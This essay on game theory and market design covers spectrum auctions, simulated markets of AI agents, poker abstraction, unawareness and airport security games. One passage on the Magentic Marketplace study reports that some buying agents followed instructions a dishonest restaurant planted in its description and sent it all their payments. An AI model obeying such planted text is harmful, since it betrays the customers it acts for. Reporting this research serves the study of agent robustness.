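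The first auction, in July 1994, sold ten nationwide paging licences for $617 million. Much larger sales followed, and many other countries copied the format.

Economists and philosophers have disagreed about how much of the credit belongs to theory. In the 2002 essay *The Economist as Engineer*, Alvin Roth compared market design to building bridges. The basic physics of a bridge is simple, but an engineer also has to deal with soil, corrosion and wind. Roth argued that market designers likewise need experiments and computation to handle complications that simple models leave out. His main example was the system that matches new American doctors to hospitals. If all the doctors apply alone, theory guarantees a stable matching, in which no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to what they got. The guarantee no longer holds when couples want jobs near each other. Roth and Elliott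 Peranson tested a new algorithm on past years' data and found that it produced stable matchings even with couples.

The experiments for the spectrum auctions took place mainly at the California Institute of Technology, where Charles Plott's group had volunteers trade under candidate rules and helped test the FCC's software. The philosopher Francesco Guala, in *Building Economic Machines* (2001), compared the result to a machine whose parts the designers had to adjust together, because a rule that worked well in one combination could fail in another. Anna Alexandrova, also a philosopher, pointed out in 2006 that no game-theoretic model covered the auction the FCC actually ran. The theorems assumed much simpler conditions, so the auction's success does little to confirm them. Wilson's account is compatible with this. He told Singh that game theory "shows you where there are problems", a more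 modest role than predicting what bidders will do.

### What the bidders did with the last three digits

The rules allowed bids of any dollar amount above the minimum. Most bids were in round thousands, which left the last three digits free for other uses.

In an auction held in 1996 and 1997, the telephone company US West was competing with a smaller firm, McLeod, for licence number 378, in Rochester, Minnesota. US West then bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two Iowa licences that it had shown no interest in before and that McLeod had seemed sure to win. Both bids ended in the number of the Rochester licence. McLeod understood the threat and stopped bidding for Rochester. The threat cost US West nothing, because McLeod went on to outbid it in Iowa.

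Peter Cramton and Jesse Schwartz found that only a small fraction of bidders in that auction regularly used coded or retaliatory bids. But those bidders won more than 40% of the spectrum and paid significantly less for it than others. The Justice Department sued three companies over coded bids in 1998, and they settled.

The FCC responded by replacing typed bids with a menu of set increments, which removed the spare digits. It also limited the number of rounds in which a company could withdraw bids, since companies had also been using withdrawals to send messages. Neither change prevents retaliation, because a bid on a rival's licence is a threat even in round numbers. From 2008 the FCC therefore usually concealed who had made each bid until the auction ended. This makes threats harder to aim, but it also deprives honest bidders of information about what informed rivals think a licence is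 worth. Other designers tightened the activity rules. Wilson describes later versions that require all of a company's bids to be consistent with a single valuation of the licences.

So even though the rules were published, the designers did not fully understand the game, because they had treated bids only as prices and the bidders also used them to send messages.

### Markets of AI agents

Software can enforce rules more strictly than an auctioneer, because a server can reject any message that has the wrong form. Microsoft used such a server in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market where AI agents order food or hire contractors for customers. The server's three functions let every agent register, request a list of the available actions, and take an action. Designers can add an action such as a refund without rewriting the agents, because agents look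 up the current list when they need it.

The protocol had five actions. Buying agents could search for businesses and send payments, selling agents could send priced proposals, and both could send text messages and collect the messages sent to them. Text messages were the least restricted part, because agents could write anything in them.

The simulation also supplied the utilities, which a real market doesn't. A customer's utility was the value of the order minus its price. An order had value only if it included every item and amenity the customer wanted, and that value was twice the average price of the items. With these numbers, Bansal and colleagues could compare the agents' purchases with the best possible ones. When the search function returned the three best matches, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the optimum. All the models did worse when they had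 to write their own queries.

The agents strongly favoured early offers, accepting the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and market. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues report that being first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but the advantage was smaller in the mildest case, where GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors and accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. Under such conditions, a business gains more from answering quickly than from cutting its prices.

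When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Some also followed fake instructions that a dishonest restaurant had planted in its description, and in several tests they sent it all their payments. Sonnet 4.5 resisted these instructions almost completely.

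Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages are out of date as a guide to current agents. But a designer doesn't have to wait for agents to improve. Stock exchanges have faced a similar race for speed. Aldridge reviews one proposed remedy, the batch auction, in which the exchange collects orders over a short interval and processes them together, so arriving first within the interval brings no advantage. A marketplace could similarly hold all proposals until a deadline and show them to the buying agent together. This would add some delay but remove the reward for speed, though an agent might still favour whichever proposal came first on the list.

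Experiments in 2026 tested whether institutions designed for people also work for AI agents, and the results are mixed. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared free negotiation between agents with centralised matching systems, using job markets, high-school admissions and nursery places as settings. One of these systems was deferred acceptance. Applicants apply to their first choices, and each employer or school provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best. Those rejected apply to their next choices, and the process repeats until no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply. The centralised systems generally produced more stable and efficient matches than negotiation.

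The agents also reported their preferences truthfully much more often than human subjects had in comparable experiments. The incentives did not seem to be the reason, since a system in which lying never helps did not always produce more honesty than one in which it sometimes does. The agents' honesty may owe more to training or to the wording of the task, so a designer who relies on it should be prepared for it to change with the next model.

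AI agents did less well in open trading. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both post offers and trade whenever two offers are compatible. Groups of people in laboratories usually reach the equilibrium price quickly. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) reran classic double-auction experiments with AI agents and found that prices converged more slowly or not at all, which left more of the possible gains from trade unrealised.

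*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) examines a harder case, in which the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, as a mechanic often does. In one-off dealings between GPT-5.1 agents, these markets mostly broke down, except when there were liability rules or the sellers were instructed to care about overall efficiency. Agents evidently need some of the same legal protections as people. The buying agents focused on price and overlooked what profit margins implied about the sellers' incentives.

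Anthropic tried the opposite approach, with hardly any rules. In December 2025, agents running on its Claude models bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees over the company's messaging system, with no set procedure for negotiating. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods. In parallel runs that mixed two models, the stronger one earned $2.68 more on average when it sold a given item and paid $2.45 less when it bought one, at a median price of $12. Yet employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair. A stronger model would have much less of an advantage in a second-price auction, because a bidder can't do better than bidding what the item is worth to them.

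In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books after a five-minute chat with each owner. They traded well, but the market fell short, mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. An agent's ranking of two books agreed with its owner's 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Better trading rules can't supply the missing information unless they also give people a way to express it.

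### Authority over the players

The FCC could impose its rules because nobody else could grant the licences, but those rules covered only the auction itself. When Switzerland auctioned four mobile licences in 2000, nine companies planned to take part. In the final days before the auction, joint ventures and withdrawals reduced them to four, and the licences sold for little more than the reserve price. No bidding rule could have prevented this, because the companies had joined together or withdrawn before the bidding began.

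Companies can also influence the rules. Milgrom and Wilson were working for Pacific Bell, a telephone company that intended to bid, although Singh's introduction says the FCC commissioned them. Other bidders hired theorists too. The companies' interests don't make the design bad, but the companies were also playing a larger game, which nobody had designed, over what the rules would be.

Other laws can also override an institution's rules. In 1996 the start-up NextWave won licences for $4.7 billion, to be paid in instalments, and two years later it filed for bankruptcy. The FCC cancelled the licences and auctioned them again. In 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that bankruptcy law had barred the FCC from cancelling them.

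Markets of AI agents so far have no equivalent of the FCC. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened a marketplace in June 2026 where agents hire and pay each other, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). Aldridge argues that existing protocols for commerce between agents lack an allocation layer, meaning rules for who gets something when several agents want it. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) distinguish between agent markets that people build deliberately and those that emerge unplanned, and between markets sealed off from the human economy and those that spill over into it. They consider auctions as one way to allocate resources fairly, but think current trends lead to an unplanned market with few barriers between it and the human economy.

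A platform can exclude an agent that breaks its rules, but the agent's owner may move it to another platform. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few platforms to control their own agents tightly while nobody has the power to settle disputes between platforms. If a customer's agent on one platform loses money to an agent on another, the customer could find that neither platform has authority over both agents.

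## What happens when the list of possible actions is incomplete?

When bidders hid messages in the last digits of their bids, the FCC stopped letting them type in amounts and made everyone choose from a menu. A poker program can also limit itself to a short menu of bets, but its opponent can still bet any amount the rules allow, including amounts the program has no plan for. Researchers have measured how much the program loses because of this.

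### A short list of bets

In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, each player receives two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages, with betting at each stage. A player can fold, call (match the other's bet), or raise by any whole number of chips up to a limit, 20,000 in the version most researchers use. If the rules fixed the size of every bet, the game would have just under 10¹⁴ decision points. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) puts the number for the no-limit game above 10¹⁶⁰.

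Until 2017 the leading programs handled this with action abstraction, which replaces a very large action set with a short list of representative actions. A typical list was fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything ("all-in"). The programs also grouped similar hands together. They then solved the smaller game in advance, usually with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), in which a program repeatedly plays against itself and shifts towards actions that would have done better.

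A model that lists more of the possible actions can produce a worse strategy for the real game than a coarser model. Sandholm (2015), in *Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games*, explains that this can happen because each model assumes an opponent who keeps to its list. In practice, finer models of large poker games have usually produced better strategies.

The stored strategy contains no reply to an unlisted bet, so the program has to treat it as a listed one. Researchers call this action translation. The simplest method is rounding. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) gives the example of treating a bid of $150 as a bid of $200.

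Rounding is easy to exploit. Suppose the list contains bets of half the pot and the whole pot, and on the last round an opponent bets *b* times the pot with a worthless hand. This bluff wins 1 pot if the program folds and loses *b* pots if the program calls, so it breaks even when the program calls with probability 1/(1 + *b*). The program should therefore call two thirds of the time against a half-pot bet and half the time against a pot-sized one. If the opponent bets 0.75 of the pot and the program rounds up to 1, the program calls half the time, and the bluff gains 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.125 of the pot on average. If the program rounds down to 0.5, it calls too often, and the opponent can profit by making the same bet with strong hands.

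In 2013 Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, proposed choosing at random between the two nearest listed bets. If the smaller is A and the larger is B, both as fractions of the pot, the program treats a bet of x as A with probability

f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / [(B − A)(1 + x)]

and as B otherwise. They named this the pseudo-harmonic mapping. For a bet of 0.75 between 0.5 and 1,

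f(0.75) = (0.25 × 1.5) / (0.5 × 1.75) = 3/7.

The program treats the bet as half the pot with probability 3/7 and as the whole pot with probability 4/7. It therefore calls with probability 3/7 × 2/3 + 4/7 × 1/2 = 4/7. This equals 1/(1 + 0.75), the calling probability at which the bluff breaks even.

Splitting by distance alone would give 50% each. That is close to the formula's result here, but the two methods differ greatly when the listed bets are far apart. For example, if the list jumps from a pot-sized bet to an all-in bet of 100 times the pot, the formula treats a bet halfway between them as all-in 98% of the time, because such a bet is much more like the all-in bet.

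Ganzfried and Sandholm showed that earlier mappings were highly exploitable, and most leading teams in the annual computer poker competition adopted the mapping they proposed. They also found paradoxes, including cases where a program did better when its list included bad actions and omitted the best ones. Even with a good mapping, the program goes on to play with the wrong pot size. If it calls the bet of 0.75, the pot grows to 2.5 times its earlier size, but the program continues with a strategy computed for a pot that grew to 2 or 3 times.

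### What a missing bet costs

Tournaments between programs did not reveal the problem. The top three programs in the 2016 competition used similar methods, and none searched for the others' weaknesses. They finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of each other (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand).

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced local best response, an opponent that searches for a poker bot's weaknesses. It can query the bot's strategy but can't see its cards. After each action by the bot, it updates the probability of every two-card hand the bot might hold, then calculates how much each of its own options would win. To simplify the calculation, it assumes that the bot may fold immediately but that nobody will bet again after that. Because it plays legal poker, it can't win more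 on average than a best-responding opponent would. Its winnings are therefore a minimum estimate of the bot's exploitability, which is how much a best-responding opponent can gain compared with equilibrium play.

Local best response won about 3.3 big blinds a hand against the bot Act1, 4.0 against Slumbot and 4.7 against the 2014 version of Hyperborean. Professionals consider a win of 0.05 big blinds a hand sizable. A player who immediately folds every hand loses 0.75 big blinds a hand, the average of the two forced bets, so each bot would have lost less than a quarter as much that way.

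Most of these losses came from grouping cards, because the bots lost heavily even to bets on their lists. To isolate the effect of the bets, Lisý and Bowling tested a bot that distinguished every hand of cards but knew only four actions (fold, call, bet the pot and go all-in). A perfect opponent limited to the same four actions could win only 0.09 big blinds a hand. When local best response could choose from 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2.4 big blinds a hand. Randomised translation reduced this to about 2.0, and local best response could win 1.8 with just a handful of unlisted sizes.

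So the bot was close to unbeatable in its own model of the game, yet in the real game it could lose over three times as much as a player who always folds. Sandholm points out that every game model of a real situation is an abstraction, and that nobody could know what such models imply about reality without results linking a model's coarseness to the quality of its solutions. Poker researchers could compare the two results because they had the complete game. An analyst who lists six possible offers in a wage negotiation can calculate how much a strategy could lose in that model, but not in the real negotiation.

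### Solving the game again from the actual bet

Two programs solved most of this problem within a few months of each other. DeepStack, which played its matches in late 2016, solves the game again from the current position whenever it has to act, instead of storing a complete strategy. It uses the actual number of chips in the pot, so it never needs to translate a bet.

A poker program that faces a bet missing from its list of actions can't treat the rest of the hand as a separate game. Brown and Sandholm (2017) show why with a coin game in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*. Player 1 sees how a coin landed and can sell it or keep it. Selling it gains player 1 $0.50 if it landed heads and loses $0.50 if it landed tails. If player 1 keeps it, player 2 guesses how it landed, and player 1 loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong. Player 2 should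 guess heads 25% of the time. If the two sale values are swapped, player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time, because the sale values affect which coins player 1 keeps. The rules and payoffs of the guessing are the same in both cases.

DeepStack therefore keeps two sets of numbers between decisions: the probability that it holds each possible hand, given how it has played, and a limit on how much the opponent should be able to win with each possible hand. It looks a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the value of the positions beyond. Moravčík and colleagues prove that if the network's errors are smaller than ε and CFR runs for T rounds, exploitability stays below k₁ε + k₂/√T, where k₁ and k₂ depend on the game.

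To play at human speed, DeepStack still includes only two or three bet sizes, plus all-in, in its lookahead. This limit invalidates the guarantee. Even so, DeepStack beat 33 professionals by about 0.49 big blinds a hand over 44,852 hands, and local best response failed to beat it. The second result is encouraging but not conclusive, because local best response also lost to the four-action bot when limited to the listed bets, even though a perfect opponent could have made a small profit with those bets.

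Brown and Sandholm's Libratus combined the old and new approaches. It used a stored strategy early in the hand, then re-solved from the third betting round onwards, repeating this after every bet by the opponent. When the opponent makes an unlisted bet, re-solving builds a new game that starts just after the bet and searches for a reply that leaves the opponent no better off than if they had chosen a listed action. In January 2017, Libratus beat four top specialists by 0.147 big blinds a hand over 120,000 hands.

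Brown and Sandholm also compared the two approaches in a smaller poker game. The players could bet 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the pot, but one player's model left out 0.75. With the pseudo-harmonic mapping, that player's exploitability was 1.465 big blinds a hand. With the best re-solving method, it was 0.119, about a twelfth as much.

Re-solving works because the rules of poker determine what can follow any bet. If someone bets 101 chips instead of 100, a program can calculate the new pot, the legal replies and the payoff at every possible end of the hand. Its list of bets was short only because solving the game with a longer one would have taken too long. In a wage negotiation, by contrast, a union might propose shares in the company, which the employer has never considered. The employer can add the proposal to its model, but it has no rules for working out how the staff will respond or what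 the shares will cost.

### Moves that a player has never thought of

Poker programmers know which bets they have left out, but players in other situations may not know that an action exists. Halpern and Rêgo (2007) study such players in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*. For example, some customers don't realise they can lodge a complaint, and an army may have a weapon that its enemy has never imagined.

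Harsanyi's lottery over types fails for such moves, because a player can't assign any probability, even zero, to something they have never thought of. In 1998 Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that economists' standard models of knowledge, which give everyone the same set of possible states of the world, cannot represent unawareness.

Economists have proposed several alternatives. In reports from 2004 and 2005, Yossi Feinberg described each player by the moves they are aware of, the moves they are aware that others are aware of, and so on. Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper published a 2006 model with several sets of states, some more detailed than others, so that each player reasons only with the concepts they have. Halpern and Rêgo use game trees, and their main example, whose players are called Ana and Ben here, is small enough to solve by hand.

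- If Ana stops, both get 1.
- If Ana continues and Ben goes left, Ana gets 2 and Ben gets 3.
- If Ana continues and Ben goes right, Ana gets 0 and Ben gets 2.

If both know the whole tree, Ben prefers left, so Ana continues and they get 2 and 3. This is a Nash equilibrium. (There is another in which Ana stops because Ben would go right, but Ben would have no reason to go right if Ana continued.) Now suppose Ana doesn't know that Ben can go left. As far as she knows, continuing leads to 0, so she stops, and they get 1 each. Knowing what Ben wants doesn't help her, because she doesn't know about the option he would choose.

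Ana may also know about left but doubt whether Ben does. If she thinks there is a probability p that he doesn't, continuing gives her 2(1 − p) on average, so she should stop if p is above one half. She may stop even when Ben does know about left. In this game Ben would gain by telling her that he knows, but a company whose customers don't know how to complain would prefer not to tell them.

Halpern and Rêgo define an equilibrium using one game tree drawn from the point of view of an all-knowing modeller, and another for each game that some player might believe is the real one. Each player has a separate strategy for each tree they might believe in. The strategies are in equilibrium if each is a best response within its own tree. They prove that such an equilibrium always exists by treating a player who knows about an action and the same player unaware of it as two different players, much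 as Selten did with Harsanyi's types.

The modeller must know every possible move, so the theory is useful to someone who understands a situation better than the people in it, but it doesn't help Ana discover moves she has missed.

A player can benefit from suspecting that she has missed something. Halpern and Rêgo let her add a "virtual" move, which stands for whatever the opponent might be able to do that she hasn't thought of, and estimate its payoffs. A government that fears an unknown enemy weapon may then prefer to make a peace offer. Halpern and Rêgo compare this to a chess program that searches a certain number of moves ahead and then estimates the value of the position. But the government's estimates are harder to check, because programmers can test theirs against huge numbers of finished chess games and nobody has a comparable record of surprise weapons.

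### Moves that the designers had missed

In 2019 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published an experiment with a game that allowed moves they didn't know about. They trained hiders and seekers in a simulated arena where the agents could walk, grab objects and lock them in place. The hiders scored when they all stayed out of sight, and the seekers scored when they saw at least one hider.

The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away first. The researchers had expected the competition to end there, but the seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box and rode the box to the hiders' shelter. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't on the ground, so a seeker on top of a box could hold on to it and move both. The hiders then learned to lock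 all the boxes before the seekers could reach them.

The researchers had given the agents a complete list of basic actions but had missed what some combinations of those actions could do. The agents found these combinations by trial and error, because the simulator calculated the result of anything they tried. Box surfing worked only because of a quirk in the simulated physics, so it would be useless to a robot in a warehouse.

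### Action sets that vary or grow

Sometimes the designer knows all the possible actions but not which will be available, as when a delivery driver finds a road closed. *Planning and Learning with Stochastic Action Sets* (Boutilier, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) analyses problems where an outside random process determines which actions are available at each step.

A driver reaches a junction with three roads, worth 10, 8 and 3. The first two are each open half the time, independently, and the third is always open. The driver takes the best open road, so reaching the junction is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 8 + 0.25 × 3 = 7.75. The Q-learning formula takes a maximum over all the actions in the next state, so it would give the junction a value of 10. Taking the maximum only over the actions available each time corrects this, and Boutilier and colleagues show that Q-learning is sound with this change.

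The driver also doesn't need a separate plan for every combination of open roads. Ten roads have 1,023 combinations with at least one open, but a single ranking covers them all. Boutilier and colleagues can compute good plans in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, provided that each action is available independently with a known probability, or that the planner can sample from an unknown distribution of available actions.

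These results require a complete list of the actions that could ever appear. They also require that the available actions be determined by a random process that doesn't depend on what the agent does. A rival who closes whichever road the driver needs most violates the second condition.

Yash Chandak and colleagues (2020) let new actions arrive during learning, as when a shop adds products that its software can recommend. Their agent has two learned parts. One chooses a kind of effect, represented as a point in a continuous space, and the other finds an available action with roughly that effect. When new actions arrive, the agent needs to update only the second part. It adapted better than agents that started learning again or added new outputs to their networks, both in a maze and in recommendation problems built from real users' data.

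This works if new actions have effects similar to those of old ones. A new road does, but a drone that lets the driver stay at home probably doesn't. Both studies also have only one learner. In a game, an opponent's new action can change the value of every action on the agent's list, even if that list stays the same.

### When the actions are sentences

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible sequences of 20 words. Most are nonsense, but the rest are still too many to list. Matching an unlisted action to a listed one is also harder with sentences than with bets, because a bet of 0.75 lies between 0.5 and 1, but nobody can calculate the midpoint between a threat and an apology.

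One solution is to plan only the actions that the sentences are about. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Meta's program Cicero, which takes this approach. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate privately and then reveal written orders for their armies and fleets at the same time. Messages affect the board only through these orders, and the set of possible orders is finite, though very large.

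Cicero predicted everyone's orders from the board and the conversations, and chose its own. Its language model then wrote each message based on the orders Cicero planned for itself and those it was seeking from the recipient. Other software filtered out messages that made no sense or would have damaged the plan. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

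This approach ignores everything about a message that doesn't concern the orders. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's actions, and didn't model how its messages might affect relationships later in the game. It could coordinate an attack but couldn't plan to spend three turns earning someone's trust. The approach also needs a second, finite set of actions for messages to refer to, which many negotiations lack because their only result is the wording of the agreement.

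Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, let a solver choose how a language model should speak. They turned three kinds of conversation into games in which each action was an instruction to the model. A player chose which day to propose when arranging a meeting, a tone such as assertive or submissive when trading fruit, and an appeal to logic, character or emotion in a debate. The model then wrote the message, and at the end another language model calculated the payoffs.

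The CFR solver improved the results modestly. In debates, where the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, following the solver's advice against an unguided model raised a player's average payoff by 0.106. The gains in the other two games were just under 0.04. When both players followed the solver, neither could gain more than 0.024 on average by switching to another strategy.

But Gemp and colleagues calculated that last figure using only the instructions on the list. When a similar test counted only listed actions, the four-action poker bot had an exploitability of 0.09 big blinds a hand, but it lost 2.4 big blinds a hand to unlisted bets. An opponent who responds to a submissive tone by inventing a rival offer might do similar damage, and the calculation can't rule this out.

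The list also omits the most important decision in the fruit game, which is how many apples to offer for how many pears. The solver chooses the tone, but the language model chooses the quantities, which the solver treats as a chance event, like the deal of a card. The actions are also unreliable, unlike a poker program's bet of 100 chips, which is always carried out exactly. In a test on 100 debate messages, another model identified the intended type of argument in 75.

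Gemp and colleagues also tried letting the program suggest new instructions and keep the ones that worked, which added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic" to the tones. Adding strategies one at a time is a general method that also works with simulators. Gemp and colleagues acknowledge that no finite number of additions can cover all of language.

Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, made the list of possible actions from things that players had said. In their version of the party game, two of the seven players are secretly werewolves. Each night the werewolves choose someone to eliminate, and each day everyone discusses who the werewolves are and votes on whom to remove. The votes and night-time choices are easy to list, so only the discussion has to be reduced to a list.

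In Xu and colleagues' method, a language model plays against itself and proposes several different statements at each turn. A program converts the statements to vectors that represent their meaning and sorts them into clusters. Each cluster counts as one action, and CFR solves the resulting game. The researchers then train the language model to prefer statements from the better clusters. The retrained model produces new kinds of statements, and the process repeats.

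The list of actions improved as it grew. In one cluster from the first round, werewolves accidentally admitted what they were. That cluster later disappeared, and in new clusters werewolves claimed to be the Seer, a villager who can check other players' identities, and made up the results of their checks. Over three rounds of training, the werewolves' win rate against the final version of the agent rose from 54% to 73%, and the villagers' rose from 18% to 27%.

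Xu and colleagues also built an agent in the style of Cicero, with a fixed list of 13 actions such as claiming to be the Seer. It won 44% of its games against the final agent, averaged over both sides, while the final agent won 50% against itself. With only 100 games on each side, the margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence that a growing list beats a fixed one.

Clustering loses the differences between statements in the same cluster. The program groups statements that are similar in meaning, but these can differ in effect. For example, "I checked Ben and he's a werewolf" and "I checked Ben and he's not a werewolf" have nearly the same words and could end up together, but the first is a reason to vote against Ben and the second is a reason not to.

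The language models in both studies are long out of date, and newer agents often work without a list of actions. The agents in Anthropic's office market, for example, had no solver to guide them. Working without a list avoids the losses from abstraction, but then nobody can calculate a best response to such an agent or determine how exploitable it is. Testers can still search for messages that exploit it, but the results give only a minimum for its exploitability, as the winnings of local best response do.

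## What does it cost to write down payoffs for a real conflict?

Poker programs have ready-made payoffs, because players compete for chips. Police who guard an airport can list their options fairly easily, since there are only so many roads and terminals to cover, but somebody has to assign numbers to how bad each possible attack would be and how much the attacker would gain from it. Several US security agencies have attempted this since 2007.

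### What a utility number means

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that people whose choices between gambles are consistent enough act as if they were maximising their average utility. To be consistent in this sense, people must be able to compare any two gambles without contradiction, must not consider any outcome so bad that they would refuse even the slightest chance of it, and must never reverse their preference between two gambles when the same third gamble is mixed into both. The zero and the unit of utility are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so saying that one player's 30 is more than another player's 20 is meaningless.

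The standard gamble is a way to find these numbers. Suppose we want to measure how bad a police chief thinks it would be to close a terminal for a day. We give a normal day a utility of 1 and a deadly bombing a utility of 0, then ask the chief to choose between a certain closure and a gamble that brings a normal day with probability p and a bombing with probability 1 − p. At some value of p, the chief will find the two equally good. The gamble's expected utility is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so this value of p is the utility of the closure.

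An answer of 0.999 means that a closure is as bad as a one-in-1,000 chance of a bombing, and 0.9999 means that it is as bad as a one-in-10,000 chance. Few people could say with confidence which answer was theirs, even though the first makes a closure ten times as bad as the second. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in 1979 that people give extra weight to certainty, which makes them reluctant to gamble and tends to push the answer up.

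The chief can at least try to answer. A security game also needs the utilities of the attacker, whom nobody can interview.

### Four numbers for each target

In a Stackelberg security game, a defender commits to a randomised schedule, and an attacker learns its probabilities before choosing a target. The defender can still gain by committing. In the small game where (Down, Left) was the only equilibrium, the row player got 2. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) uses the same game to show that a row player who commits to a coin toss between the two rows gets 3.5 on average. The column player then expects 1 from Right and 0.5 from Left, and so chooses Right, where the row player gets 3 or 4 with equal probability.

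If the defender covers a target with probability x, an attack on it gives the two sides these expected payoffs:

Defender: x Rᵈ + (1 − x) Pᵈ

Attacker: x Pᵃ + (1 − x) Rᵃ

R stands for a reward and P for a penalty. The defender gets the reward if a patrol is covering the target; otherwise, the attacker gets it.

The first two rows of the table below are an example from *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010). The other two rows add a less valuable target.

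| | Covered | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Main terminal, defender | 5 | −20 |
| Main terminal, attacker | −10 | 30 |
| Small terminal, defender | 5 | −15 |
| Small terminal, attacker | −6 | 14 |

Suppose the defender sends its only patrol to the main terminal 60% of the time and to the small one 40% of the time. The attacker expects 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 30 = 6 from the main terminal and 0.4 × (−6) + 0.6 × 14 = 6 from the small one. By convention, an indifferent attacker chooses the target that is better for the defender, which here is the main terminal. The defender then expects 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−20) = −5, the best result that any split of the patrol's time can achieve.

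If the attacker's reward at the main terminal is really 28, not 30, attacking it is worth only 5.2 to the attacker. The attacker then chooses the small terminal instead, and the defender's payoff falls to −7. A defender who knew the correct reward could have got −5.3 by covering the main terminal slightly less, so a small error in a number that nobody can measure lowers the defender's payoff by about 1.7.

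The compact form needs only these four numbers for each target. A full payoff matrix needs two numbers for every pair of defender and attacker actions. *IRIS*, by Tsai, Rathi and colleagues, gives the example of three guards and ten targets, where the defender has 120 ways to place the guards. The full matrix has 120 × 10 × 2 = 2,400 entries, while the compact form has 40.

The saving depends on the assumption that the payoffs depend on which target the attacker chooses and whether a guard is there, but on nothing else about the schedule. Under that assumption, a guard at the next terminal who could arrive within a minute has no more effect on the payoffs than one on the far side of the airport.

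### Los Angeles airport

In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to decide which inbound roads should have vehicle checkpoints. In November they started using it to assign bomb-sniffing dogs to the airport's eight terminals. In the largest game for the dogs, the police had 784 possible actions and the attacker had 8. Written out in full, this game has 784 × 8 × 2 = 12,544 payoffs for a single type of attacker, compared with 32 in the compact form.

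Jain and colleagues report that security experts supplied formulae for turning conditions such as passenger numbers into payoffs, instead of anyone typing in thousands of values. ARMOR stored the payoffs for a wide range of conditions, so officers didn't have to enter them for each day's schedule. For the checkpoints, Pita and colleagues based the payoffs on the chance of catching an attacker on a given road (which falls as traffic increases), the damage an attack by that road could do, and the attacker's capability. The two sides' payoffs were not exact opposites, partly because even a captured attacker might value the publicity. The formulae are confidential, so outsiders can't check them.

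ARMOR also had to allow for different types of attacker, as in Harsanyi's lottery. A well-financed terrorist group could do much more damage than an amateur, so each type had its own payoffs. The experts had to say how likely each type was, for example 20% for the group and 80% for the amateur. The police wanted at least four types.

The developers didn't expect the model to contain everything the police knew, so they let officers force a checkpoint at a certain place and time, forbid one, or require at least one within a set of time slots. Too many such changes would have ruined the calculated probabilities, so the program warned officers when they forced an unlikely combination or forbade a likely one. Officers disliked the early schedules for the dogs, which were too detailed, and preferred looser ones.

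In practice the officers left the schedules alone, which Jain and colleagues take as a sign that the officers thought them good. But the officers may have just missed the errors. A random schedule is supposed to look arbitrary, so an officer who reads one has little chance of noticing that a payoff behind it is wrong.

### Air marshals

The US Federal Air Marshal Service (FAMS) puts undercover officers on passenger flights. In July 2006 a federally funded research centre advised it to choose flights less predictably, according to *Federal Air Marshal Service*, a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Tambe's group at the University of Southern California, which had developed ARMOR, then built IRIS, a scheduling program for FAMS.

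The number of flights made it impractical to ask for payoffs one at a time. In a test on real data, there were 2,571 flights to and from a single region in one week. Each flight needed four payoffs, so somebody would have had to enter 10,284 numbers.

Tsai and colleagues asked about the attributes of flights instead. They built on an existing method that divides terrorism risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence. Users gave values to attributes such as the cities a flight connects, its path and its number of passengers. The program then looked up each flight's attributes in a database and calculated the flight's payoffs from the users' values. In the same test this took 114 entries, about 1% as many, and ten times as many flights would not have required more. Users could still correct the payoffs of an individual flight.

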